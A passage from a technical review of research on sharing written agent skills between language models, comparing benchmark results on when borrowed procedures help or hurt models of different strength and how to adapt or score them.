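One task was to predict whether a Python program would crash. A small model had missed that comparing text with the number 0 causes an error. The advice was to check the types of the actual inputs and report the earliest failure. Faisal and colleagues then gave the other small models advice based on one model's mistakes, and found it helped in some cases. They suspected it might help when both models fail on the same examples, since language models often share mistakes.

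Changing the kind of work can affect a skill's results more than changing the model. Belikova and colleagues developed one skill for PDF files from project managers' tasks and another from data scientists' tasks. The skills improved results in their own roles by 11.7 and 6.2 points, respectively. When the researchers swapped the skills, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because project managers mostly needed summaries and data scientists needed to extract data.

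### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a useful procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities. When a model uses only its own skills, its score depends on both, so a low score could come from a poor skill or from a failure to follow a good one. Exchanging skills between models lets researchers tell these two causes apart.

The Qwen models give the clearest comparison. The table shows their mean gains over no skill on the five WikiSkill benchmarks.

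| Consumer | 4B model's skills | 27B model's skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 12.3 (own) | 16.6 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 17.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 14.5 | 23.9 (own) |

With skills written by either the 4B or the 27B model, the 9B model gained about 5 points more than the 4B model did. Both models were given the same text, so that difference must come from how well they carried the skills out. Replacing the 4B model's skills with the 27B model's added another 4 to 5 points for both models, which must be due to the skills themselves. The 9B model gained 17.5 points from its own skills, hardly more than from the 4B model's, so it was apparently no better than the 4B model at finding procedures, although it was better at using them.

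The 27B model fits the pattern less well. It gained less than the 9B model from the 4B model's skills, mainly because of ALFWorld, where it gained 19.3 points compared with the 9B model's 34.5. The 27B model had less room to improve there, since it solved 52.8% of the tasks without a skill, compared with 34.7% for the 9B model. It also belongs to a newer generation of Qwen models, so size isn't the only difference.

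On OfficeQA, the 4B model's skills slightly lowered its own score, from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised the 27B model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%, almost as high as the 27B model's own skills did. The 4B model had written a good search procedure that it couldn't follow. When Tang and colleagues read the trajectories, they found that small models lost track of the search instructions in the long documents and went back to reading in their usual way.

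GPT-5.6-luna had the opposite problem in the image experiments. Its skills raised its own score by 23.6 points, from 43.0% to 66.6%, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's by only 6.8 points. Yang and colleagues explain that a model writes procedures to suit its own abilities. GPT-5.6-luna's procedures depend on reliable coding, so steps that work for it fail silently when a weaker model writes the code. The 27B model's skills may have suited the 9B model better because they depended less on reliable coding.

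A strong writer's skills can still help weaker models. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote skills for four WikiSkill benchmarks, and they helped the 4B model on all four. The image skills were recipes for complicated programs, where one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. Mistakes may matter less with other kinds of instruction.

Some parts of a skill may transfer better than others. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of 500 widely used skill packages into plans for the whole task, advice for particular situations, guidance on specific tools, and scripts. About 97% of the packages contained at least two of these. A reminder to check the units before comparing two numbers could help almost any model, while guidance on a particular tool helps only if the receiving model's harness provides that tool.

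The harness can also affect scores more than the skill does. Zhao and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on AutomationBench in two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Without a skill, it scored 20.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in Codex. With skills developed by their method, CDSE, it scored 32.9% and 47.1%. Moving the model to Codex without a skill raised its score more than adding skills in Claude Code did. Comparing a borrowed skill in one harness with a consumer's own skill in another would therefore be a poor test of the skills.

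## Why a borrowed artifact can make a model worse

An artifact that harms one model may help another. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption (2026)* found that artifacts made the consumer perform worse in a quarter of its writer-consumer pairings. Researchers have traced such losses to three kinds of mismatch: the artifact contains workarounds for its writer's weaknesses, it leaves out steps that a stronger model takes without being told, or its level of detail doesn't suit the consumer.

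### Workarounds for the writer's weaknesses

The largest drop in the WikiSkill experiments was on SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets by running commands. Gemini-3.5-Flash solved 50.5% of the 280 test tasks with no skill and 18.1% with skills from Qwen-3.5-4B. The effect of these skills varied widely across the five models that used them.

| Consumer | No skill | 4B model's skills | Gain over nothing |
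|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B (the writer) | 14.6 | 21.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | −32.4 |

The better a model was at spreadsheets without skills, the more these skills hurt it. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two large losses are not due to chance.

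Tang and colleagues analyzed the errors and found two causes. First, the 4B model's skills included advice to use single-line Python commands and rules for converting text. This helped the 4B model avoid crashes, but it discouraged Gemini from writing one script for the whole task, which Gemini could have done. Second, the skills divided checking into many small steps, each with its own tool call, so Gemini sometimes used up its allowed turns before it finished the task.

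WikiSkill's validation test can't catch this problem, because it measures only the score of the model that wrote the skills. Gemini also couldn't leave the skills unopened, since their full text was in its instructions. Tang and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with the workarounds deleted or with more turns, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed. Spreadsheet skills from Qwen-3.6-27B raised Gemini's score to 63.4%, so the problem lay in the 4B model's skills, not in borrowing itself.

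Advice fitted to another model's mistakes often has very little effect. In *Surrogate Fidelity (2026)*, 11 models took a language-inference test with system prompts optimized for one another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and models gave the same prediction as before on about 90% of questions. Those prompts affected single answers, whereas the spreadsheet skills changed how an agent used its turns.

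Workarounds written for one model can also stay in use after developers switch to a model that doesn't need them. In its guide to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic advises developers moving to this more capable model to reconsider which instructions, tools and guardrails are still necessary.

### Steps that a stronger model takes unprompted

The opposite problem arises when a weaker model uses a skill that works well for a stronger one. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that doesn't explicitly require an agent to inspect its input or verify its result. A strong model does both anyway, but a weak model skips these steps and fails.

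Their method finds such gaps by comparing the two models' trajectories on the same task. A language model first turns each trajectory into a list of steps. Every step gets one of six roles (SETUP, EXECUTE, VALIDATE, RECOVER, OUTPUT or OTHER) and a more specific label. The method then pairs steps from the two lists, keeping them in order, at the following costs:

- 0 if the role and the specific label both match
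- 0.5 if only the role matches
- 0.75 if only the specific label matches
- 1 if neither matches
- 1 for each step left without a partner

The *edit distance* is the total cost of the cheapest pairing. Dividing it by the number of steps in both lists makes long and short runs comparable. In the paper's example, each run has five steps and the distance is 4.0, so the result is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. These invented runs give the same numbers:

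| Strong model | Weak model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SETUP: read the request | SETUP: read the request | 0 |
| SETUP: inspect the sheet | – | 1 |
| EXECUTE: write formulas | EXECUTE: write formulas | 0 |
| VALIDATE: read back the cells | – | 1 |
| OUTPUT: save the file | OUTPUT: save the file | 0 |
| – | RECOVER: rewrite a formula | 1 |
| – | RECOVER: delete a formula | 1 |

A value of 0.40 is high. Pairing two steps adds at most 1 to the distance, so two five-step runs can be at most 5.0 apart, which gives a maximum value of 0.50.

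The number alone isn't enough to identify what to repair, so a second model, the diagnoser, looks for steps that the weak model omitted, performed carelessly, added wrongly or took in a different order, and for skills it failed to open. It groups similar problems across 20 training tasks, and a patcher edits the skill. The weak model then tries the tasks again. After up to six rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest score on 30 validation tasks.

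One repair took more than one attempt. An early patch led GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate its spreadsheets after editing them, but the model treated a report of zero errors as proof of success. In one task it only checked that the file existed, and in another it read row 4 when the results were in row 3. The next patch required it to reopen the saved file, check the cells named in the request and several others, and keep working if any were wrong.

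### What the repaired skills achieved

Lan and colleagues started from published skills that already helped the strong models, including Anthropic's spreadsheet skill. They tested the skills on spreadsheets, OfficeQA and data analysis (DABench). Their baseline was EvoSkill, a method that learns only from the weak model's failures. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer | Gain over nothing |
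|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 | 33.0 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 3.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 | 1.5 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 8.6 |
| DABench | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 6.0 |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 8.7 |
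| | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 |

The original skill lowered the weak model's score in six of the eight cases. The repaired version beat the original every time, by 12.8 points on average, but part of that improvement came from undoing the original's harm. Compared with using no skill, the repaired version raised scores by 8.5 points on average, or 5.0 without GPT-4.1-mini's unusually large gain on spreadsheets. Several of the smaller gains could be chance, such as GPT-4.1-mini's gain on OfficeQA, which is one question out of 70. None of the weak models wrote a skill from scratch, so the repaired skills can't be compared with ones the weak models wrote themselves.

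The edit distances only partly fit the idea of omitted steps. With the original spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4-mini followed the strong model's procedure more closely, with its average distance falling from 0.227 to 0.111, but its score fell from 48.0% to 39.5%.

Some repairs changed existing instructions as well as adding steps. The original spreadsheet skill required agents to always write formulas instead of fixed values, but the version adapted for GPT-5.4-mini allows fixed values when the user asks for them.

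GPT-5.4, the strong model in the comparison, benefited too. It solved 59.0% of the spreadsheet tasks with no skill and 67.5% with the original. With the skill adapted for GPT-4.1-mini it reached 76.5%, and with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini, 81.3%. (One pass over the 200 test tasks can't produce 81.3%, so that score must come from repeated runs or a different number of tasks.)

Lan and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-5.4 takes the missing steps only some of the time, and that explicit instructions make it more consistent. But the repaired skill also contains advice on types of request that recur in the benchmark, such as averaging the latest few values in a row with gaps, and this advice could help any model. Repairing the skill from GPT-5.4's own failures, or giving GPT-5.4 the EvoSkill version, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

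When a model fails a task despite having a skill, the skill often already states the requirement that the model broke. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 607 tasks with skills written by people. On average, the skills helped every model slightly, with no clear difference between strong and weak models. The researchers then selected 103 tasks on which skills helped stronger models much more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on these tasks, the model broke a requirement stated in the skill.

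Some weak models tried to call a file format, such as xlsx, as if it were a tool. Others worked on an example from the skill instead of the user's task, or completed only some of the requirements. A skill for a weak model may therefore need clearer organization and required checks more than extra information.

### Too much detail or too little

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the level of detail directly in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*. They rewrote one library of skills for ALFWorld, the household simulation, in a shorter and a longer form, keeping the same principles. The concise rule for heating something reads "Open microwave, put object in, heat it." The moderate version adds when to apply it. The detailed version lists six exact commands and two common mistakes, so it arguably adds some content as well as length.

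The libraries were tested on four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and then on three Gemma3 models. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | No skill | Moderate | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 16.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 36.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
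| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 44.3 |

Qwen3-8B did best without skills. Yu and colleagues found that it normally solved tasks with short, direct sequences of actions, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate too much. With the moderate library, it completed only 6 of the 35 tasks that involved putting one object somewhere, down from 19, but it completed 5 of the 16 tasks that involved heating objects, up from 1.

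Yu and colleagues conclude that no simple rule links a model's size to the best level of detail. However, their Qwen scores seem to come from two different mixes of tasks. The percentages for the one-object tasks fit a total of 35 in the no-skill and moderate conditions, but 31 or a multiple of 31 in the concise and detailed conditions. It is therefore safer to compare concise and detailed skills with each other than with no skill. All four models with up to 12 billion weights did better with concise skills than with detailed ones, and all three larger models did better with detailed skills. Some of the gaps are small, and each condition has only about 140 tasks.

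Skill Transfer helped weak models by making instructions more explicit, which seems to contradict this finding. But Lan and colleagues added instructions where a particular model had gone wrong and tested the result, while the detailed library expanded every rule whether or not the model needed it. A small model may benefit from one extra check but lose track of a long list.

Level of detail may matter less on other tasks. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents (2026)* compared ways of presenting a skill on 30 tasks with two models. The differences between these presentations were smaller and less stable than the difference between having a skill and having none.

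### How MASA fits skills to a model

To adapt a library to one consumer, Yu and colleagues developed MASA (Model-Aware Skill Alignment). A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, receives a *model card* describing the consumer's design, training, strengths and weaknesses. It reads the consumer's failed trajectories and rewrites the skills in two stages:

1. It revises general advice, such as how to search a room, and keeps a revision only if the consumer's average reward on all kinds of task improves.
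2. It revises the advice for each kind of task separately. Here it keeps several versions and returns to any that look promising or that it has rarely tried.

The reward for an attempt is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a penalty for the share of actions that changed nothing. The penalty discourages skills that lead the model using them to repeat useless commands.

The skills differ in strategy as well as length. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Qwen3-4B tended to guess at similar colours, so its skill requires an exact match. Qwen3-8B gave up on products too easily, so the advice in its skill is to buy the closest match for partial credit. Qwen3-14B spent too long deliberating, so the instruction in its skill is to leave at once if the exact colour is missing.

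| Consumer | ALFWorld, no skill | Shared library | One rewrite | MASA | WebShop, no skill | Shared library | One rewrite | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 34.6 |

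"One rewrite" means that DeepSeek adapted the library once, using the model card but no trials. This usually helped a little on ALFWorld and not at all on WebShop, so most of MASA's gain came from repeated testing. Yu and colleagues report no test of one model using a library that MASA had adapted for another. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gain depends on fitting the skills to a particular model and how much any model would get from a better-tested library.

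### One version for each consumer or one for all

In the EvoMoSkill tests, which did make that comparison, the library trained for each model performed better. Adaptation therefore helps, but a developer has to weigh that benefit against the work of producing and maintaining a version for every model that uses the library.

MASA's second stage alone takes about 6,000 attempts per consumer, because it runs ten rounds for each of six kinds of household task and evaluates each candidate with 100 attempts. Skill Transfer needs about 300 runs of the weak model, plus a strong model that can already solve the training tasks. Both methods also need tasks with checkable results, and a developer who changes the original skill may have to repeat the work for every version.

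Some methods adapt skills with less computation. Yu and colleagues trained a 4B model on the results of MASA's searches to rewrite skills in a single pass. On three kinds of household task absent from its training, the three larger Qwen models scored 7 to 13 points higher with its rewrites than with DeepSeek's single rewrites. The advantage was only 1.5 to 3 points when the 4B model's training included no household tasks. *SkVM (2026)* describes a system that measures 26 basic capabilities for each combination of model and harness, then adjusts a skill where it requires more than that combination can do. A developer can reuse the measurements for later skills.

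Yang and colleagues compared two ways of rewriting skills on their 103 selected tasks. In both, Kimi-K3 rewrote each skill once without seeing any trajectories. In one condition it was told only to make the skill work for all models, and in the other it was given instructions based on weak models' common failures. Three weak models each scored 5 to 6 points higher with the second approach. When weak models rewrote their own skills this way, they did worse on average than with the originals. The better rewrite was designed for weak models in general rather than one particular model, so a developer might need only two versions of a skill, one for weak models and one for strong ones.

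There is also good evidence for sharing a single version:

- *SkillSmith (2026)* reports that a skill built for Qwen3.6-27B also helped two other models on two benchmarks. The gains over nothing ranged from 8 to 48 points.
- *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey (2026)* reports that one revised library improved all five models tested, compared with the original library.
- *Skill Use or Skill Theater? (2026)* found that paraphrasing a skill or changing its name largely preserved its effect, while replacing its content removed the largest gains.

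*SkillAdam (2026)* reports that GPT-5.4-mini, using skills optimized for GPT-5.5, reached 81.3% of GPT-5.5's score on average, compared with 76.2% for skills from a rival method. These ratios are weaker evidence for sharing, because a weaker model would usually score lower even with skills that suited it perfectly.

A shared skill is more likely to work if its writer can separate what the task requires from one model's habits. *MemCollab (2026)* proposes doing this by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts from different models and recording what made the difference. Belikova and colleagues' mixed-model workplace skills succeeded, which supports the idea.

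Anthropic's *best practices* for skills recommend exact commands for fragile operations, such as changing a database, and general directions where many approaches could work. They also recommend testing a skill with every model that will use it. The evidence favours starting with one shared version, comparing each model's scores with and without it, and adapting it only for models whose scores fall or barely improve. When scores are near 50%, this comparison needs about 200 tasks in each condition for a 10-point loss to be twice its standard error.

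## What predicts that an artifact will help another model

Testing a skill on every model that might use it takes hundreds of runs per model, so developers would save a lot of work if they could predict which skills will help. They could have the strongest available model write the skill, or have someone read it and judge whether it looks useful. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, a paper by researchers at Fudan University, Microsoft and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested both methods and found neither reliable.

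### Skills based on the consumer's own attempts

The study used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-9B as consumers. All but Qwen3.5-9B, which couldn't reliably follow the writing procedure, also wrote skills.

For each pairing, the consumer first attempted half of a benchmark's tasks without a skill. The writer read the resulting trajectories one at a time and noted up to three lessons from each. It merged these notes in groups of ten until a single set remained, then turned that set into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The consumer then attempted the other half of the tasks with the full skill in its instructions. Each score is an average of three runs.

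The writer therefore always worked from the consumer's own trajectories, so the results show how well one model can advise another after reading a record of its work. They are weaker evidence about skills that a model develops from its own experience and then passes on, as in the WikiSkill experiments, where the model that wrote a borrowed skill had also made the attempts behind it.

Five writers, six consumers and five benchmarks give 150 results. Compared with using no skill, scores rose in 112 cases (75%), fell in 37 (25%) and stayed the same in one. Across all 150, scores rose by an average of 2.3 points. Only one loss exceeded 5 points, and some of the smaller ones could be chance.

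### Extraction efficacy and target evolvability

Let Δ(w, c) be consumer c's gain over nothing on one benchmark, with a skill that writer w wrote from c's trajectories. The study averages these gains in two ways:

- The *extraction efficacy* of a writer is the mean of Δ(w, c) over all six consumers. It measures how much the writer's skills help.
- The *target evolvability* of a consumer is the mean of Δ(w, c) over all five writers. It measures how much the consumer benefits from skills based on its own attempts.

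For example, Flash-Lite's spreadsheet skills raised the six consumers' scores by 14.66, 4.50, 5.33, 6.17, 3.34 and 1.16 points. Its extraction efficacy on that benchmark is the average of these gains, 5.86 points.

The table compares the writer with the highest extraction efficacy on each benchmark with the writer that scored highest there without a skill.

| Benchmark | Scores up | Scores down | Mean gain | Best writer | Strongest at the task | Its rank as a writer |
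|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 15 | 14 | 0.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1st of 5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 26 | 4 | 3.6 | Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | 5th |
| SWE-bench-Verified (software repair) | 26 | 4 | 2.1 | Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | 3rd |
| SEAL-0 (web search) | 20 | 10 | 2.3 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5th |
| Berkeley function calling | 25 | 5 | 2.9 | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.5-35B | 5th |

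On three of the five benchmarks, the model that was best at the task was the worst at writing skills for it, although on one of them, function calling, it came last by only 0.03 points. The clearest case is spreadsheets, where GPT-5.4 gained 14.66 points from a skill written by the much lighter Flash-Lite but only 4.33 from one it wrote itself. Both models wrote their skills from the same GPT-5.4 trajectories. Without a skill, Flash-Lite solved 25.0% of the spreadsheet tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 37.2%.

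In general, however, a model's strength at a task is a poor predictor of how well it will write skills for other models. Averaged over all five benchmarks, skills from Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini each raised scores by 3.1 points, those from GPT-5.4 by 2.1, and those from Gemini-3.1-Pro by 1.8. Qwen3.5-35B was weaker than GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at most of the tasks, and its skills helped least, raising scores by 1.3 points.

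A model's strength is also a poor guide to how much it benefits from using skills. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest average score without skills but gained only 1.2 points on average, compared with 4.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.9 for Qwen3.5-9B. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 improved whichever model wrote the skill, while Flash-Lite and the two Qwen models got worse on average.

Five of the consumers also wrote skills, so the same results can be used to compare how each did with another model's skill and with its own. The other model's skill did better in 44 of 100 comparisons and tied in 3, and the average difference was about 0.1 points in its favour. Changing the writer can therefore help a particular consumer a lot, but choosing another writer at random would gain almost nothing on average.

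*SkillGen* (2026) found a similar pattern with skills that came entirely from another model. In 120 comparisons between different writers and consumers, 70% of scores stayed the same or rose, and 42% rose by more than 5 points. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the best skills for ALFWorld, and GPT-5.4-nano wrote the best ones for ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Neither model was among the strongest at the tasks.

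### Layout and a reader's opinion

If the writer's strength doesn't predict a skill's value, the text itself might. The Fudan and Microsoft researchers first tested layout by having GPT-5.4 rewrite one spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and ordinary prose, keeping the content the same. They tried each version on six models and detected no difference between layouts for any of them. Changing the writer, which also changes the content, made a clear difference for five of the six.

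They then asked GPT-5.4 to read two skills written for the same consumer and benchmark and choose the one that would produce better results. The majority of nine votes was right for 46.4% of the 151 pairs, about the same as chance.

The judge did worst where the choice mattered most, picking the better skill only 15.8% of the time on pairs whose measured gains differed by at least 5 points. That percentage would fit 3 correct answers out of 19, so the number of pairs may be small, but it suggests that the judge favored something that made skills worse.

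The two skills that gave GPT-5.4 gains of 14.66 and 4.33 points on spreadsheets illustrate the problem. GPT-5.4's own skill contains sensible general advice, such as "resolve the contract before coding" and edit "minimally and safely". Flash-Lite's skill warns that the harness doesn't calculate formulas, so a cell containing a formula may have no value for the grader to read. It tells the agent to compute the result in Python and write the number instead. It also recommends deleting rows from the bottom up, because deleting a row shifts every row below it.

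### Criteria that matched the results

To find out what the judge was missing, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 17 pairs of skills with large differences in measured gain, and told it which skill in each pair had worked better. It proposed seven criteria that might explain the differences. The researchers kept the three that agreed best with the measured gains:

- The skill explains how failures happen, not just that they do.
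- It gives specific steps that refer to the actual objects and tools.
- It lists risky actions that the agent must not take.

Each of these three criteria favoured the better skill in 65% to 66% of pairs. Two of the rejected criteria, describing how tools behave and covering unusual cases, reached 63%, so the choice of these three may not matter much. When the judge scored skills on the three criteria, its accuracy on the 151 pairs rose from 46.4% to 73.8%. It also chose correctly in most of the pairs with the widest gaps.

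The judge's accuracy on these 151 pairs doesn't show how well it would do with new skills, because the researchers derived the criteria from the same results and kept those that fitted best. They report no test on fresh pairs. It's also unclear how they selected the 151, because about 260 pairs in the published results meet the stated condition of a difference above 0.5 points.

A further experiment provides better evidence because it used the criteria to produce new skills. The researchers added the three criteria to the writer's instructions and tested the resulting skills with three consumers on three benchmarks. All nine scores were higher than with the ordinary skills, by 1.55 points on average, although five of the improvements were one point or less. For comparison, GPT-5.4 had listed likely qualities of a good skill, such as clarity, completeness and a neutral tone, without seeing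 any results. Adding those qualities to the instructions lowered scores by 0.6 points on average.

Across these nine cases, the average gain over using no skill rose from 2.2 points with the ordinary skills to 3.8 with the new ones. But the criteria didn't eliminate negative transfer. Qwen3.5-35B still scored 3.1 points lower on ALFWorld with the new skill than with none. It's unclear whether the new skill helped Gemini-3.1-Pro on spreadsheets, because the model scored 36.8% with it and the paper gives its score without a skill as both 37.5% and 35.8%.

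Specific advice may also depend on the harness. The warning about formulas helps when the harness never calculates them, but Anthropic, which wrote its spreadsheet skill for other circumstances, tells agents to prefer formulas. When the researchers repeated some spreadsheet tests in Claude Code and Codex, the skills raised scores by only 0.4 points on average over 12 pairings. With GPT-5.4-mini's skill, GPT-5.4 had gained 9.0 points in the original harness, but it lost 5.5 in Codex. It also had less room to improve in Codex, where it solved 53.5% of the tasks without a skill, compared with 37.2% in the original harness.

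### One skill for every consumer

In the main experiment, each consumer received skills based on its own attempts, so no two consumers used the same skill. To separate the skill's effect from the consumer's, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini write one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's trajectories and another from Qwen3.5-9B's. They then gave both skills to all six consumers.

The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts raised every consumer's score, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill based on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts brought smaller gains and lowered some scores, including GPT-5.4's by 2.0 points. Because all consumers of a skill receive the same text, no property of the text alone can predict these differences between them.

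A skill written from a model's own attempts wasn't necessarily the one that helped it most. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote a skill from each model's own attempts, Qwen3.5-35B gained 5.5 points and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 2.7. Both did better with the skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts.

One possible reason is that GPT-5.4's trajectories contained more successes. In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini wrote skills from sets of trajectories with different shares of successes, from none to all. Sets with only failures consistently produced the worst skills. The best mixture was mostly successes for spreadsheets and mostly failures for ALFWorld, where failed attempts show which actions are invalid. Belikova and colleagues had found that weaker models' attempts made better workplace skills. The two findings are compatible if a writer needs some successes to learn a procedure and some failures to learn what can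 go wrong.

*SkillRevise* (2026) also gave skills produced by GPT-5.5 to four other models. These skills raised all four models' scores compared with no skill, but skills revised for each model raised them more. The test was limited to 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded. This probably favoured GPT-5.5's skills, which makes the revised skills' consistent advantage more convincing.

### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

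How much work a skill covers can also determine whether it is useful again. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills for whole tasks with skills for subtasks, and skills in text with skills in code. Each model reused only skills it had written itself, so the results are about transfer between tasks and are only indirect evidence about transfer between models.

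The experiments covered 11 models, from Gemma-3-4B to Gemini-3.1-Pro, on AppWorld (everyday apps), OfficeBench (office documents) and KramaBench (data analysis). One type of agent worked through each task in a single loop and wrote one skill at the end. The other divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each. Before each later task or subtask, the harness retrieved up to five skills with similar descriptions.

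For example, one AppWorld task required the agent to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart that also held other products. The code skill for the whole task filters the cart, finds a payment card and address, and places the order, with "weightlifting bench" as the default product. The subtask skills, by contrast, are separate functions for logging in and reading the cart, removing products that don't match a keyword, and paying with a valid card. An agent could also use the payment function when ordering other products.

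The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over all models and benchmarks.

| Skills | Whole-task agent | Subtask agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| Text | 20.9 | 26.7 |
| Code | 18.0 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills lowered the average score by 1.2 points in text and 4.1 in code. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points in text and 0.5 in code. The averages are close, but all four effects kept their direction and approximate size when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models with the tasks in a different order.

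The subtask agent also plans and summarizes its work, so it might have scored higher because it was a better agent, not because its skills were better. To check, Feng and colleagues gave its skills to the whole-task agent, using two of the models. That agent scored 9.9 points higher on average with the subtask skills than with its own. On AppWorld, it did worse with its own skills than with none, but the subtask skills raised its score 12.4 points above the no-skills baseline. The advantage therefore came largely from the skills rather than the agent using them.

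For transfer between models, the result suggests dividing a library into parts that recur in many tasks. This should help any model find something relevant, but it doesn't ensure that the model can carry out what it finds.

### The utility score

Feng and colleagues also developed a score that estimates a skill's usefulness before any agent uses it. It is based on the idea that a useful skill should closely resemble at least one real task and be relevant to many.

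An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, measures the similarity cⱼ between the skill's description and each of N task instructions. Similar texts have values near 1. The score then combines two quantities:

- specificity = the share of pairs of tasks that are no more similar to each other than the skill is to its closest task
- abstractness = exp(H) / N, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ and pⱼ = exp(cⱼ / 0.1) / Σ exp(cₖ / 0.1)
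- utility = specificity × abstractness

Each pⱼ is task j's share of the skill's relevance, and the shares add up to 1. Their entropy, H, is higher when they are more equal. The number exp(H) can be read as how many tasks the skill is relevant to. It equals N if all the shares are equal and approaches 1 if one task has nearly all the relevance.

Suppose there are four tasks, and the similarities between their six pairs are 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. Three invented skills would score as follows:

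| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order weightlifting benches | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Remove products by keyword | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Work carefully | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The skill for ordering benches closely matches one task but has little to do with the rest. The advice to work carefully is equally relevant to every task but resembles none of them. The skill for removing products scores highest because it resembles the tasks fairly well and is fairly evenly relevant across them.

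Feng and colleagues grouped tasks by the average utility of the skills retrieved for them. Between the lowest and highest groups, the success rate rose from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent and from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent. Some of this increase may reflect differences between benchmarks, because KramaBench had both higher utility scores and higher success rates than AppWorld.

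Feng and colleagues avoided that problem with a more direct test. They split each library into a high-utility half and a low-utility half, then ran the whole-task agent on the same tasks with each. The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. Each difference is uncertain by itself, but their agreement suggests that the score is somewhat useful for choosing between skills.

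The score uses a skill's description and ignores its contents, so a broken function with a good description could score highly. It also gives a skill the same value for every consumer, although GPT-5.4-mini's single spreadsheet skill helped one consumer five times as much as another. A developer could use the score to discard skills that are too narrow or too vague, but would still need to test the rest on the intended model.

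### Text against code

Feng and colleagues found that text worked better than code, which seems to conflict with the success of tools written in code. For example, Tam and colleagues trained a small model to write tools, and its tools helped a 350M model from another family. The results probably differ because of how each experiment tested the code and how the consumer used it.

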